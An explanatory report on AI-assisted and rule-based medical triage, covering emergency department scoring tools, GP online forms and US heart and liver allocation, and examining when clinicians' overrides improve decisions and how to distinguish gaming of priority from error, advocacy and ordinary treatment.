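# Overrides and gaming in AI-assisted medical triage

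## How automated triage ranks patients, and where people can step in

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when a health service cannot treat all of them at once. It determines who sees a doctor first in an emergency department, and it can determine who lives in organ transplantation, where the shortage is permanent. Nurses and doctors have long sorted patients by judgement, and many still do, but software now does a growing share of the work. A program takes facts about each patient, called inputs, such as a blood pressure, a laboratory value or an answer on a form. From these it computes a triage score, a number or level that sets the order in which staff treat patients or offer them a scarce resource.

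No score gets every patient right, so most systems let someone depart from the ranking, which is called an override. Overrides are meant to correct the score's mistakes, but a person can also use one to move a patient up the ranking who is no sicker than the others. Changing the inputs can have the same effect. Gaming means using inputs or overrides to make a patient's claim to priority look stronger than the facts support.

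The order in which patients are treated matters because capacity rarely matches need. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) puts visits to US emergency departments at more than 145 million a year, with demand far above supply. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. The best measurements of gaming come from organ allocation, but they apply to AI triage only by analogy. Organ allocation rules are algorithms, but for decades medical committees wrote them by hand, and most involve no machine learning.

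### One patient at the emergency desk

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with chest pain. A nurse records her age and sex, how she arrived, her main complaint, her active medical problems and her vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen, temperature and blood pressure). The system that Levin and colleagues studied uses these as its inputs.

Machine-learning models, which are programs fitted to the records of past patients, use the inputs to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will need intensive care or die in hospital, that she will need emergency surgery, and that she will be admitted. The system then uses thresholds to convert these probabilities into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. If either of the first two probabilities is high enough, the recommended level is 1 or 2. Otherwise, it is 3, 4 or 5, depending on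 the chance of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short written explanation. The nurse then assigns a level, which may differ from the recommended one.

Each level is a priority tier, a group of patients whom staff treat as equally urgent. Patients in levels 1 and 2 go straight to evaluation. Those in levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where many never need a bed. Patients in level 3 typically join the ordinary queue and wait longer. If the woman's predicted risk falls just below the threshold for level 2, she joins that queue, though a slightly faster pulse might have put her in level 2. A point like this, where a small change in an input produces a large change in priority, is called a cliff edge.

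The five-level scale is older than the software. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from immediate threats to life at level 1 to minor complaints at level 5. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* notes that nurses apply it differently, partly because its criteria leave room for interpretation. Nurses can over-triage, rating a patient as more urgent than they are, or under-triage, rating them as less urgent. The AI systems recommend a level on such a scale, and the nurse decides which level to assign. Levin and colleagues studied a system that ran in three emergency departments of a single US health system. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* describes another, on trial in nine emergency departments in Shanghai in 2025, that takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the wording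 of the complaint and recommends one of four levels.

### Forms, hearts and livers

Patients in England often first contact their general practice through an online form. Since 1 October 2025, NHS England, which runs the National Health Service there, has required every practice to keep its form open throughout the working day, at least for non-urgent requests. Patients sent 6.5 million requests in September 2025, 50% more than a year earlier, according to NHS England's *Millions more online consultation submissions by patients to practices in September* (2025). NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, May 2026* (2026) reports 8.0 million requests for that month, 5.5 million of them clinical, but notes that the count is incomplete.

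Most of the process behind such a form may involve no AI. *How patients experienced an online GP consultation system* (Moschogianis, Darley and colleagues, 2024) describes Patchs, a widely studied example, in which patients describe the problem in their own words and answer four to six questions from a chatbot, including what worries them and what they hope for. Staff then read the request and reply. The basic version does not rank requests, but an optional add-on uses a trained model to flag urgent and emergency requests from the patient's text and advise the patient what to do, such as going to an emergency department. The ISRCTN trial entry *AI triage in general practice* (2024) describes a comparison of at least 20 practices with the add-on and 20 without, due to end in April 2026. In July 2026, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announced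 an AI triage tool in the NHS App, with questions that adapt to earlier answers, for all the app's users by April 2028. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, which introduces an evaluation of such tools, notes that little is known about how well the existing ones work, or for whom.

US heart allocation runs on fixed rules. Since 2018 it has sorted adult candidates into six tiers, called statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets policy for the national waiting lists, drew up the criteria, and OPTN's *Proposal to Modify the Adult Heart Allocation System*, which went out for public comment in 2016, gives an idea of how exact they are. One route into status 1 is through ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The candidate must be an inpatient at the hospital that listed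 them and in shock from heart failure. Within one 24-hour period in the week before ECMO, three readings must coincide:

- systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg;
- cardiac index, the blood pumped per minute adjusted for body size, below 1.8 litres per square metre (below 2.0 for a patient already on a drug that strengthens the heartbeat);
- pulmonary capillary wedge pressure, a sign of blood backing up behind the heart, above 15 mmHg.

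A hospital that could not take these measurements may offer other evidence, such as recent resuscitation. It submits all this on a justification form. The status lasts seven days, and to extend it, the hospital applies to a regional review board of the transplant system. The board's review is retrospective, meaning it happens after the priority has taken effect. If a candidate still on ECMO gets no extension, the hospital may assign status 3. If the hospital files no form at all, the candidate drops to status 6, or to status 5 if also waiting for another organ.

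The heart scheme ranks patients largely by the treatment they are receiving. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, a patient on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that a doctor threads into the main artery, qualifies for status 2, while a patient with a durable implanted pump is generally assigned status 4.

Liver allocation relies far more on laboratory values. For most US adults the ranking depends on the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, a score from 6 to 40 in which higher means sicker. The original formula had three inputs: bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails to clear it; creatinine, a marker of kidney function; and the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots.

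MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Later versions added sodium, then albumin and the patient's sex. Researchers derived the weights statistically from past patients, but the formula does not update itself, and anyone with the blood results can calculate the score by hand. In the original version, a rise in creatinine from 1 to 2 mg/dL adds between six and seven points, whatever the cause. Because the score is a number on a long scale, with no broad tiers, the jumps in priority are smaller than those in the heart system.

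### Three places to step in

A person can change the result at three points along the way from patient to treatment.

People can first step in at the input, when a patient chooses the words on a form, a nurse takes the pulse, or a doctor orders a blood test or picks a device. Age, which is in the record, is harder to change than pain, which the patient reports. A balloon pump is an unusual input because it both supports a failing heart and qualifies the patient for a higher status. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that some teams choose devices partly to raise the patient's status.

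Once a patient has a score, a clinician can file an exception request, which asks for a higher priority than the standard criteria give. In liver allocation, the classic case is a patient with liver cancer, whose blood results can look nearly normal while the tumour grows. For hearts, OPTN said it was moving from three tiers to six partly because the old criteria served some groups of candidates so badly that their doctors often had to request exceptions. All existing exceptions were due to lapse when the new scheme began, and hospitals could apply again for patients who still did not fit the criteria.

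In emergency departments and general practice, staff can override a classification without requesting approval from a board. A nurse who disagrees with a recommended level assigns another. Staff at a GP practice can decide that a request filed as administrative is really clinical, or the reverse, and NHS England leaves the meaning of "urgent" to local clinical judgement.

The last point where people can step in is after the list is ordered, when the body running the allocation can skip patients on it. This is called a bypass or, in the official term for organs, allocation out of sequence. In the United States, the decision is up to organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that place organs from deceased donors. The policy permits a bypass when they judge that the organ might otherwise go to waste. An organ deteriorates outside the body, every offer takes time, and a list may have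 hundreds of candidates whose hospitals can each decline. So the organisation may send an open offer to several hospitals at once, or place the organ directly with one of them. Emergency departments and GP practices have no separate allocation body, because the people who read the score also run the queue.

### What each party stands to gain

Patients have the most obvious interest, which is to be seen sooner or to get an organ in time. They also know things about their condition that nobody else can check. Until a member of staff looks at a GP form, the options the patient selected help determine whether the system files the request as clinical or administrative.

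*Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* reports that triage nurses typically prefer to over-triage, to be sure that patients get care. A nurse gains nothing personally from moving one stranger ahead of another, but the fear that a patient will collapse in the waiting room pushes the nurse to rank patients as more urgent. Over-triage for this reason is caution, and it would be a stretch to call it gaming, but it still moves patients up the queue.

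The treating doctor is in a more awkward position, because a transplant cardiologist owes loyalty to their own patient, has never met the others on the list, and controls several of the inputs. One check is that devices carry their own risks (a balloon pump can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs), so a doctor who chose one only to raise a patient's status would expose that patient to harm.

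Hospitals also have financial and reputational reasons to want higher priority for their patients. A transplant centre earns money from each operation, and a national registry rates it twice a year on deaths among its waiting patients, how quickly they get transplants, and whether the new organ still works after one year. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that a centre with a poor rating can lose its insurance contracts or even its certification. Higher priority for its own candidates helps a centre's ratings on waiting-list deaths and transplant speed.

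A crowded emergency department gains financially from moving patients through quickly, and rating any particular patient as more urgent doesn't help with that. In the three departments that Levin and colleagues followed, the share of visits in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after the AI tool was introduced, the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the departments handled 9.6% more visits. Revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two six-month periods. The estimated gain in operating margin is $12.6 million if most costs are fixed and $0.9 million if every visit costs the average amount. This was a before-and-after comparison, and several of its authors work for companies in the Danaher group, which sells diagnostic equipment, so the size of the effect deserves some caution, though the direction of the financial incentive is clear enough.

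Procurement organisations want to place as many organs as they can with little logistical effort, and federal regulators now monitor how many they waste. A bypass helps them place organs with less effort and waste fewer. Anagnostides and colleagues also raise the possibility that a good relationship between an organisation and a particular hospital could turn into collusion.

Gaming pressure is the net gain any of these parties can expect from gaming, given the rules, the chance of success and the penalty. It differs greatly between a nurse at a desk and a hospital whose transplant candidate is one status too low to get a heart.

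### Every promotion is also a demotion

Priority in a queue is relative, so if the ninth patient moves to third place, six others each move down one, even though their own conditions have not changed. This happens whether or not the promotion is deserved. A doctor who asks for an exception for one patient is therefore also asking for several others to wait longer, most of whom the doctor will never see.

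When one patient is moved up, how much the others lose depends on what is scarce. In an emergency department it is usually time, and a well-run department can make up some of the delay. A donated heart can go to only one person, so whoever would otherwise have received it has to wait for the next suitable one. Among the most urgent US heart candidates between 2010 and 2024, Anagnostides and colleagues found a median time to transplant of 26 days and a median time to death of 36 days. These figures combine today's status 1 with the broader top tier that preceded it, so they don't reflect a single set of rules. But 13.7% of the deaths they counted came within a week of listing, and for patients that ill, a few places on the list may determine whether they live long enough to get a heart.

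## What overrides are for, and whether they improve decisions

An override can move a patient up or down. A nurse might see a patient turning grey at the desk and assign level 2 where the software recommended level 3. Or the nurse might change a recommended level 2 to level 3 because the patient's pulse is fast from running to the door. Moving a patient up needlessly makes other patients wait longer, while moving one down by mistake can leave a dangerously ill person in the waiting room. In organ allocation, exception requests go only upward, since no transplant doctor has a reason to ask a review board to lower their own patient's status.

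Overrides also differ in how easily staff can make them. An advisory system recommends a triage level and leaves the decision to the nurse, as in the three emergency departments that Levin and colleagues studied. In a binding system, such as US heart allocation, the ranking stands unless someone uses a formal procedure to change it.

Most overrides concern a single patient, but some cover a whole group. A hospital might tell its nurses to rate every chemotherapy patient with a fever as level 2, whatever the software recommends. This is close to a change in the rules, and researchers can test it by checking the outcomes of the many patients it covers to see whether they really were at higher risk. An override for one patient is harder to test because it often rests on a detail that may never recur. If the patient turns out to be fine, the nurse may have been wrong, or the early treatment may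 have worked.

### The argument for discretion

The case for letting clinicians depart from a score depends on four claims:

1. The score omits facts that bear on how urgent the patient is.
2. The clinician knows some of those facts.
3. The clinician acts on them, and not on loyalty, fear or money.
4. The errors that overrides correct outweigh the errors they add.

All four conditions have to hold. A doctor can know something useful about a patient and still do more harm than good by overriding too often or for the wrong patients.

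How often an override has to be right depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a nurse's upward overrides are right in a proportion *q* of cases, and leaving an urgent patient in the queue does *c* times as much harm as promoting someone who didn't need it. Upward overrides then do more good than harm when

*q* × *c* > 1 − *q*, or equivalently *q* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

A nurse who often overrides the AI to raise a patient's priority, and is usually wrong, may still be making sensible decisions. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as raising a patient's priority needlessly, upward overrides need to be right more than 10% of the time. Downward overrides need to be right more than 90% of the time.

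That reasoning is much weaker for organ allocation. A heart candidate who moves up without need may take a heart from someone who then dies waiting, so the two mistakes are nearly equally harmful. *c* is then close to 1, and exceptions have to be right about half the time for their benefits to match their harms.

### What scores leave out

Some of the best evidence that doctors know things a score leaves out comes from patients with acute bleeding in the gut. Emergency physicians have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home, and guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a simple points table based on blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and medical history.

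*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a way to test whether physicians add anything to this score. The researchers compare patients whom the score cannot separate because their recorded facts are the same or nearly so. If physicians had nothing else to go on, their decisions within such a group would be unrelated to which patients later turned out to be seriously ill. In the hospital data the two were related, so the physicians were using information that the score lacked. But the score was still arguably more accurate than the physicians overall, so establishing the second claim in the argument does not establish the fourth.

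*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies a stricter test to the same patients. It checks whether physicians' decisions contain a signal that no feasible algorithm could extract from the recorded data. This test is stricter because a physician may beat a points table only because the table is crude, and a better program using the same records might do as well as the physician. How long an override is needed depends on where the missing fact is. If it is in the record, the hospital can improve the score, but if the doctor saw or heard it and nobody wrote it down, only the doctor can supply it.

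In heart allocation, the standard criteria fit some patients badly. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) followed all 17,116 adults listed for a heart in the United States between November 2018 and the end of 2022. Among candidates who entered the list at status 3 by exception, 12.0% had congenital heart disease, against 1.0% of those who entered by meeting the standard criteria. Stiff or abnormally thick hearts were also more common among the exceptions, at 8.3% against 2.1%. The criteria give higher priority to patients on certain devices, but these devices are often unsuitable for patients with such conditions, so a doctor may have no way other than an exception to show how ill they are.

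The two groups at status 4 were also quite different. Nearly half of the candidates who met the criteria had an implanted pump supporting the left side of the heart, which many people live with for years, compared with 1.0% of the candidates with exceptions. Of the candidates with exceptions, 56.2% were on drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, compared with 18.4% of those who met the criteria.

Coemans and colleagues conclude that the system should use more of the objective data it already collects, so that fewer patients need exceptions. They point to France, which since 2018 has ranked most heart transplant candidates by a risk score based mainly on kidney function, bilirubin, use of ECMO, and a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. A few patients whom the score fits badly still get extra points.

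### How nurses do against the software

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative field study of AI triage so far. It reports the clinical effects of the five-level tool whose finances Levin and colleagues analysed. Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before the tool's introduction with the 180 days after it in each of the three departments, covering 174,648 visits. The departments adopted the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. For each patient, nurses recorded whether they agreed with the recommended level.

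After the change, nurses assigned 39.7% of patients to level 3, the middle level, down from 48.8%, according to Levin and colleagues. Nurses also became better at spotting the patients who would later die in hospital or need intensive care. But seasonal changes in who comes to an emergency department could explain part of the result.

The most useful finding on overrides is that nurses with high rates of agreement with the tool generally did better than the AI alone, while those with low rates always did worse than it. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a repost of a news article, quotes the passage from the paper that reports this.

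Both groups of nurses had the same permission to override the software. When a nurse accepts a recommendation, the nurse and the software give the same answer, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where the nurse overrode it. If both groups were judged against the software on the same patients, overrides must have improved accuracy on balance among the nurses who seldom used them and reduced it among those who used them often.

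Taylor and colleagues note that the high-agreement nurses may have been better clinicians, with a better sense of when the software was right, so the comparison does not justify pushing other nurses to agree more. Pressing a weaker nurse to agree would remove some bad overrides, but it would not improve that nurse's judgement about the remaining ones. A comparison between nurses also cannot show which kinds of override worked, because the same nurse may be excellent at spotting a stroke that the software missed and poor at judging abdominal pain.

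A larger test of nurses' judgement had less favourable results, although it was not a study of overrides. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked 574 triage nurses at six New York hospitals to predict whether each patient would be admitted. Over two months, the nurses made predictions for 46,912 visits. They were right 81.6% of the time, and a machine-learning model was right 85.4% of the time. Siding with the nurse whenever the two disagreed would therefore have produced about 1,800 more errors than using the model alone.

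The researchers also tried counting the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's prediction. At the setting they used for this test, the model was 86.7% accurate alone and 86.2% accurate with the nurse's vote, so the nurses appeared to add no useful information.

But the model already had much of the nurses' knowledge. Its inputs included the nurse's written notes and the triage level the nurse had assigned, which was one of the strongest single predictors. A nurse who noticed that a patient looked ill had probably already passed that on. The yes-or-no format also didn't capture how sure the nurse was, which seems to matter. Nover and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses predicted admission correctly 68.9% of the time and did worse overall than an objective scoring tool. When the nurses were confident that a patient would be admitted, they did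 better than the tool. Cameron and colleagues suggested using the tool by default and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain.

Admission is also an imperfect measure of who was right. Hospital staff decide whom to admit based on available beds and home circumstances as well as illness. Triage is about how soon a patient needs care. For example, a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home the same day.

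The value of an override also depends on the quality of the tool. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two chatbots on children's cases, using physicians' ratings as the standard. The nurses were 53.1% accurate, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. If the nurses had overridden the chatbots whenever they disagreed, they would on balance have made ChatGPT's ratings worse and Grok's better. A hospital that replaces its triage software therefore can't assume that its old evidence on overrides still applies.

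*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a similar split among judges making bail decisions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Judges face different incentives from nurses, but in both settings an average across everyone hides a minority, or perhaps a majority, whose overrides improve decisions.

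There is still little evidence on triage itself. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) searched six databases for studies published from 2014 to 2024 and found only eight that applied AI to emergency triage and reported on workload, safety or triage performance. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* (Hong, Crowder and colleagues) describes the effect of such tools on patients' outcomes as poorly defined. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows each override of a deployed AI triage tool, separates upward from downward overrides, and checks what happened to the patients.

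### When staff accept a wrong recommendation

Permission to override protects patients only if staff use it when the software is wrong. Accepting the software's output is quicker than working out why it might be wrong, and triage staff have little time. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study of nurses in China, reports that a nurse has three to five minutes to weigh the complaint, the vital signs and the history and make a triage decision.

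Experiments on diagnosis show how strongly AI suggestions can sway clinicians. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 45% of the time.

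Showing the reasons behind a prediction may not help much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The explanations were highlighted areas on an X-ray, whereas the triage tool that Taylor and colleagues tested gives its explanation in a written sentence. That might work better, but a plausible sentence could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Both experiments concern diagnosis under test conditions, so they apply to triage only by analogy.

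A wrong classification can also delay the moment at which anyone has a chance to correct it. Cai and Zychlinski, in *When AI Is Not Enough*, built a mathematical model of a radiology department where AI sorts scans into a queue of suspected positives and a queue of suspected negatives. Radiologists review every scan, but they reach one queue sooner than the other. Their formulas show what happens to the patients whom the AI misses. Take 1,000 scans, and suppose that 100 of the patients are ill, that the AI detects 90% of the ill, and that it clears 90% of the healthy. The numbers work out as follows:

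| Queue | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Share of patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected positive | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Suspected negative | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

The queue that radiologists usually reach last contains ten ill patients and 810 healthy ones. Each of the ten ill patients needs an override, but a radiologist who has just seen dozens of normal scans has little reason to expect the next one to be abnormal.

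The model also includes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer given. Cai and Zychlinski represent it as extra time, because radiologists take longer to correct a wrong AI result than to confirm a right one. In extreme cases the extra time outweighs the benefit of sorting, so a department would do better without AI triage. This result comes from a model and simulations, not measurements in a working department. The model may also overstate how well human review works, because it counts anchoring only as lost time and leaves out the errors that radiologists never catch.

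Colleagues can add to the pressure. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, then told Hart to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start fluids through a drip. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an advisory flag can reach a nurse as an order from a superior, so that overriding the flag also means disagreeing with a colleague.

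Deference also makes gaming more likely to succeed. A nurse who usually accepts the recommended level will also accept one based on an exaggerated symptom, instead of using an override to correct it.

### Deaths among heart candidates with exceptions

Heart allocation allows a more direct test of whether overrides go to the right patients, because the national registry records who received an exception and who died waiting. The heart rules don't use machine learning, so the results apply to AI triage only by analogy.

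A candidate qualifies for an exception if the transplant doctor believes that their urgency and potential benefit are about the same as those of other candidates at the requested status. If doctors and review boards apply that standard well, candidates with exceptions should die at about the same rate as those who met the criteria for the same status. Coemans and colleagues compared the two groups, accounting for changes in candidates' status while they waited. They counted deaths on the list together with removals because the patient had become too sick or medically unsuitable.

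The table gives the rate of these outcomes as a multiple of the rate at status 6, the least urgent. A figure of 10 means that, at any given time, candidates were dying or becoming too ill for a transplant ten times as fast as those at status 6.

| Status | Met the standard criteria | Listed by exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

At the top two statuses, candidates with exceptions had a lower risk of dying without a transplant than those who met the standard criteria, by 28% at status 1 and 24% at status 2. Yet they received hearts just as quickly. A critic can fairly say that exceptions gave some patients the same chance of a heart as others who were more likely to die without one. The candidates with exceptions also appeared somewhat less ill on clinical measures. At status 1, 54.1% of them were on ECMO when they were listed,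 compared with 70.3% of those who met the criteria. At status 2, their average systolic blood pressure was 105 mmHg, compared with 98 mmHg for the standard group.

One argument for the exceptions is that candidates with a status 1 exception had about three times the risk of those who met the criteria for status 2. The same was true of status 2 exceptions compared with standard status 3. Without the exception, many of these patients would have waited among people in much less danger. The system has no status between 1 and 2, so status 1 was the closest fit. Coemans and colleagues therefore conclude that the exceptions are appropriately placed.

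Both arguments cite the same figures accurately, but they differ on what an exception is for. If a candidate with an exception should be as sick as the typical patient at the new status, candidates with exceptions at statuses 1 and 2 are, on average, not sick enough. They easily qualify if they only need to be closer to the new status than to the one below. The gaps between statuses are so wide that a patient can be much less sick than average for one status and still much sicker than the typical patient at the status below.

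The averages also can't show whether every exception was deserved. When doctors obtained status 2 exceptions for candidates already on the list, those candidates had mostly been at status 4 or 6. Suppose that roughly three-quarters of all candidates with status 2 exceptions were as ill as those who met the criteria, and the rest were no sicker than a standard status 4 patient. Their combined risk would be roughly 7.8, the figure in the table. The average would be the same if all of them were slightly less ill than those who met the criteria. The first case would mean a serious problem with a minority of requests, while the second would mean hardly any problem.

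Candidates with exceptions were at higher risk than those who met the criteria, by about 50% at status 3 and 57% at status 4, and they received hearts sooner. At these statuses, doctors seem to have used exceptions as defenders of overrides hope, to find patients whom the criteria had underrated. Fewer hearts were at stake, however, because doctors used exceptions most at status 2. Of the candidates who first became active on the list at status 2, 37% did so by exception.

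The top two rows are harder to interpret because Coemans and colleagues could not see why doctors asked for each exception, or which requests the boards refused. Review often comes after the higher status takes effect, so some patients probably received a heart before a board turned them down, which would lower the death rate among exceptions. Other studies of the period also found that status 1 exceptions carried a lower risk than standard listings, but one, which covered a shorter period and defined deaths on the list differently, found no difference at status 2.

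Mortality on the waiting list also measures only part of the standard, which refers to benefit too. A patient with a slightly lower chance of dying soon might live much longer with a new heart than a sicker patient would, and waiting-list deaths don't measure that difference.

The number of exceptions is itself a warning sign. Coemans and colleagues cite research showing that exception requests rose from 3.4% to 17.8% after OPTN introduced the six statuses, which it had hoped would reduce them. The share of heart recipients who had an exception at the time of transplant rose from 10% to 32%. These increases could mean that the new criteria describe too few patients well, or that doctors learned how useful an exception was. The third claim in the argument for discretion concerns doctors' motives, which the registry does not record, so death rates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

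### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override AI systems used for emergency patient triage. It classes these systems as high-risk, which places extra duties on their suppliers and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A separate article requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

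These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, which include triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as some medical devices. The Act's definition of AI generally excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an allocation scheme like the US heart statuses would probably fall outside it.

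Article 14 requires that a nurse be able to override the system, but not that the nurse do so for a particular patient. It also leaves open how an employer may treat a nurse whose override turns out badly. A nurse who expects blame for a wrong override, but none for following a wrong recommendation, has a good reason to defer to the system. The study of Chinese emergency nurses found that they were unclear about their own responsibility when AI is used in triage.

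Some new state laws in the United States regulate insurers, not bedside triage. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires that a licensed doctor or other qualified professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers therefore cannot leave that decision to software, but the act gives emergency nurses no specific right to reject a recommended triage level.

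Employers and unions can provide some of that protection themselves. According to TechTarget, UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, worked with its nurses' union when it introduced an AI triage tool. Nurses were assured that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. An employer can withdraw an assurance more easily than a clause in a union contract, but the assurance directly addresses the fear of blame, which a design requirement like Article 14 does not.

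## Telling gaming apart from error, advocacy and treatment

A hospital that promises not to punish nurses for overriding the software still has to deal with anyone who invents a symptom to get a patient seen sooner. The two acts can look alike, since in both a patient moves up the queue and a clinician says the patient needed it. A useful definition of gaming has to distinguish inventing a symptom from overriding the software, making a mistake, arguing openly for a patient, or changing a treatment because the patient got worse.

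### What counts as gaming

A person is gaming triage when they use an input or an override to make a patient's claim look stronger than the facts support, at least partly to raise the patient's priority. Anagnostides and colleagues call one version, choosing heart devices to raise a patient's status, the "device game". They connect it to strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory about people who alter their data to get a better result from an algorithm. The standard example is a borrower who wants to look less likely to default. Altering the data has drawbacks, especially when the altered version is far from the truth, so the person weighs them against the gain.

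A false report and an unneeded device both fit that theory, but they leave different traces. Let *R* be the score computed from the reported inputs, *A* the score that the patient's actual condition and treatment would give, and *N* the score the patient would have had if priority had not influenced anyone's decisions. Then

*R* − *N* = (*R* − *A*) + (*A* − *N*).

The first bracket measures false reporting, which an auditor with the full medical record can often determine. The second measures how much the hope of priority changed the care itself, which no record contains because nobody observes *N*.

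A positive second bracket isn't always gaming. Suppose a doctor orders an overdue blood test in the hope of raising a patient's MELD score. If the test shows that the patient's liver is failing faster than anyone knew, the facts support the higher score.

Three questions help to sort real cases. Is any statement false? Would the person have done the same thing if it had brought no priority? Could the people who run the queue see what the person did, and why? The second question works only for acts that have another official purpose, such as treating or measuring. It doesn't help with a doctor's exception request, because the whole purpose of the request is to gain priority.

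### Acts that resemble gaming

A nurse who accidentally types a pulse of 120 for a patient whose pulse is 102 may move the patient up, but this is an honest error because the nurse wasn't trying to achieve that. Typing errors should lower priority about as often as they raise it, whereas false inputs from gaming mostly raise it.

Cautious over-triage, like gaming, shifts ratings in one direction, so a one-sided pattern doesn't prove gaming. A cautious nurse gives the level she thinks is safe, and would give the same level to any stranger with the same symptoms. She would be gaming if she knew that a patient could wait but recorded severe pain to get him seen sooner.

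A doctor who files an exception request is advocating openly, because the doctor is acknowledging that the patient doesn't meet the standard criteria. The request is honest even if the doctor is wrong about how ill the patient is. It becomes gaming when the doctor exaggerates the symptoms or leaves out a test result that would get the request refused.

Doctors also change treatments for ordinary medical reasons. If a heart patient's blood pressure collapses and the team inserts a balloon pump, the patient's status rises because the patient is sicker, and the team would have used the pump under any allocation rule.

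Some hospitals code a diagnosis as more severe than it is so that an insurer pays more. This is dishonest, but the aim is higher payment rather than moving a patient up a list. It can still distort triage if the triage score uses the same record, or if developers train a model on records with inflated diagnoses.

Fraud is a legal category that overlaps with gaming and broadly involves a knowing falsehood for gain. Billing for a visit that never happened is fraud but not gaming. If a hospital uses a balloon pump on a patient who doesn't need it and records its use truthfully, it may be gaming without committing fraud.

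An advantage can also be unfair without being gaming. Hull, Mullen and Kirkpatrick (2024), in *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum*, recall the case of Steve Jobs, who lived in California and received a liver in Tennessee. He had the money to join several waiting lists around the country. It was reported as unfair at the time, but the rules allowed it, and nobody had to misstate how ill he was.

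### Five cases

The table applies the three questions to five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Is anything false? | Would it have happened without the priority gain? | Is it disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A borderline heart patient gets a balloon pump that also raises her status | No | Uncertain | The pump is, the motive isn't |
| A hospital reports worse results at once and better ones late | No single report is | Probably not | No |
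| A nurse raises a level because she distrusts the AI | No | The question doesn't apply | Yes |
| A patient ticks a symptom he doesn't have because the form offers no other way to reach a doctor | Yes | No | No |
| A surgeon reports dialysis that never took place | Yes | No | No |

The balloon pump is the hardest case to judge. Suppose drugs and a pump would serve the patient about equally well, and her doctor picks the pump because it also brings status 2. Hull and colleagues ask who could fault a doctor for that. The choice doesn't harm her, and everything in the record is true. But the pump counts toward status 2 as a sign of how ill a patient is, and a patient who would have done as well on drugs is probably less ill than the pump suggests. If the prospect of priority decided the choice, it is mild gaming. It isn't gaming, though, if her heart is failing as badly as those of other status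 2 patients, because the facts then support her place.

The doctor may not know which consideration decided their choice. Motives are easier to infer from many patients than from one. Hull and colleagues cite research in which doctors appeared to overtreat patients on the heart transplant waiting list who were not in shock more where local competition for hearts was greater.

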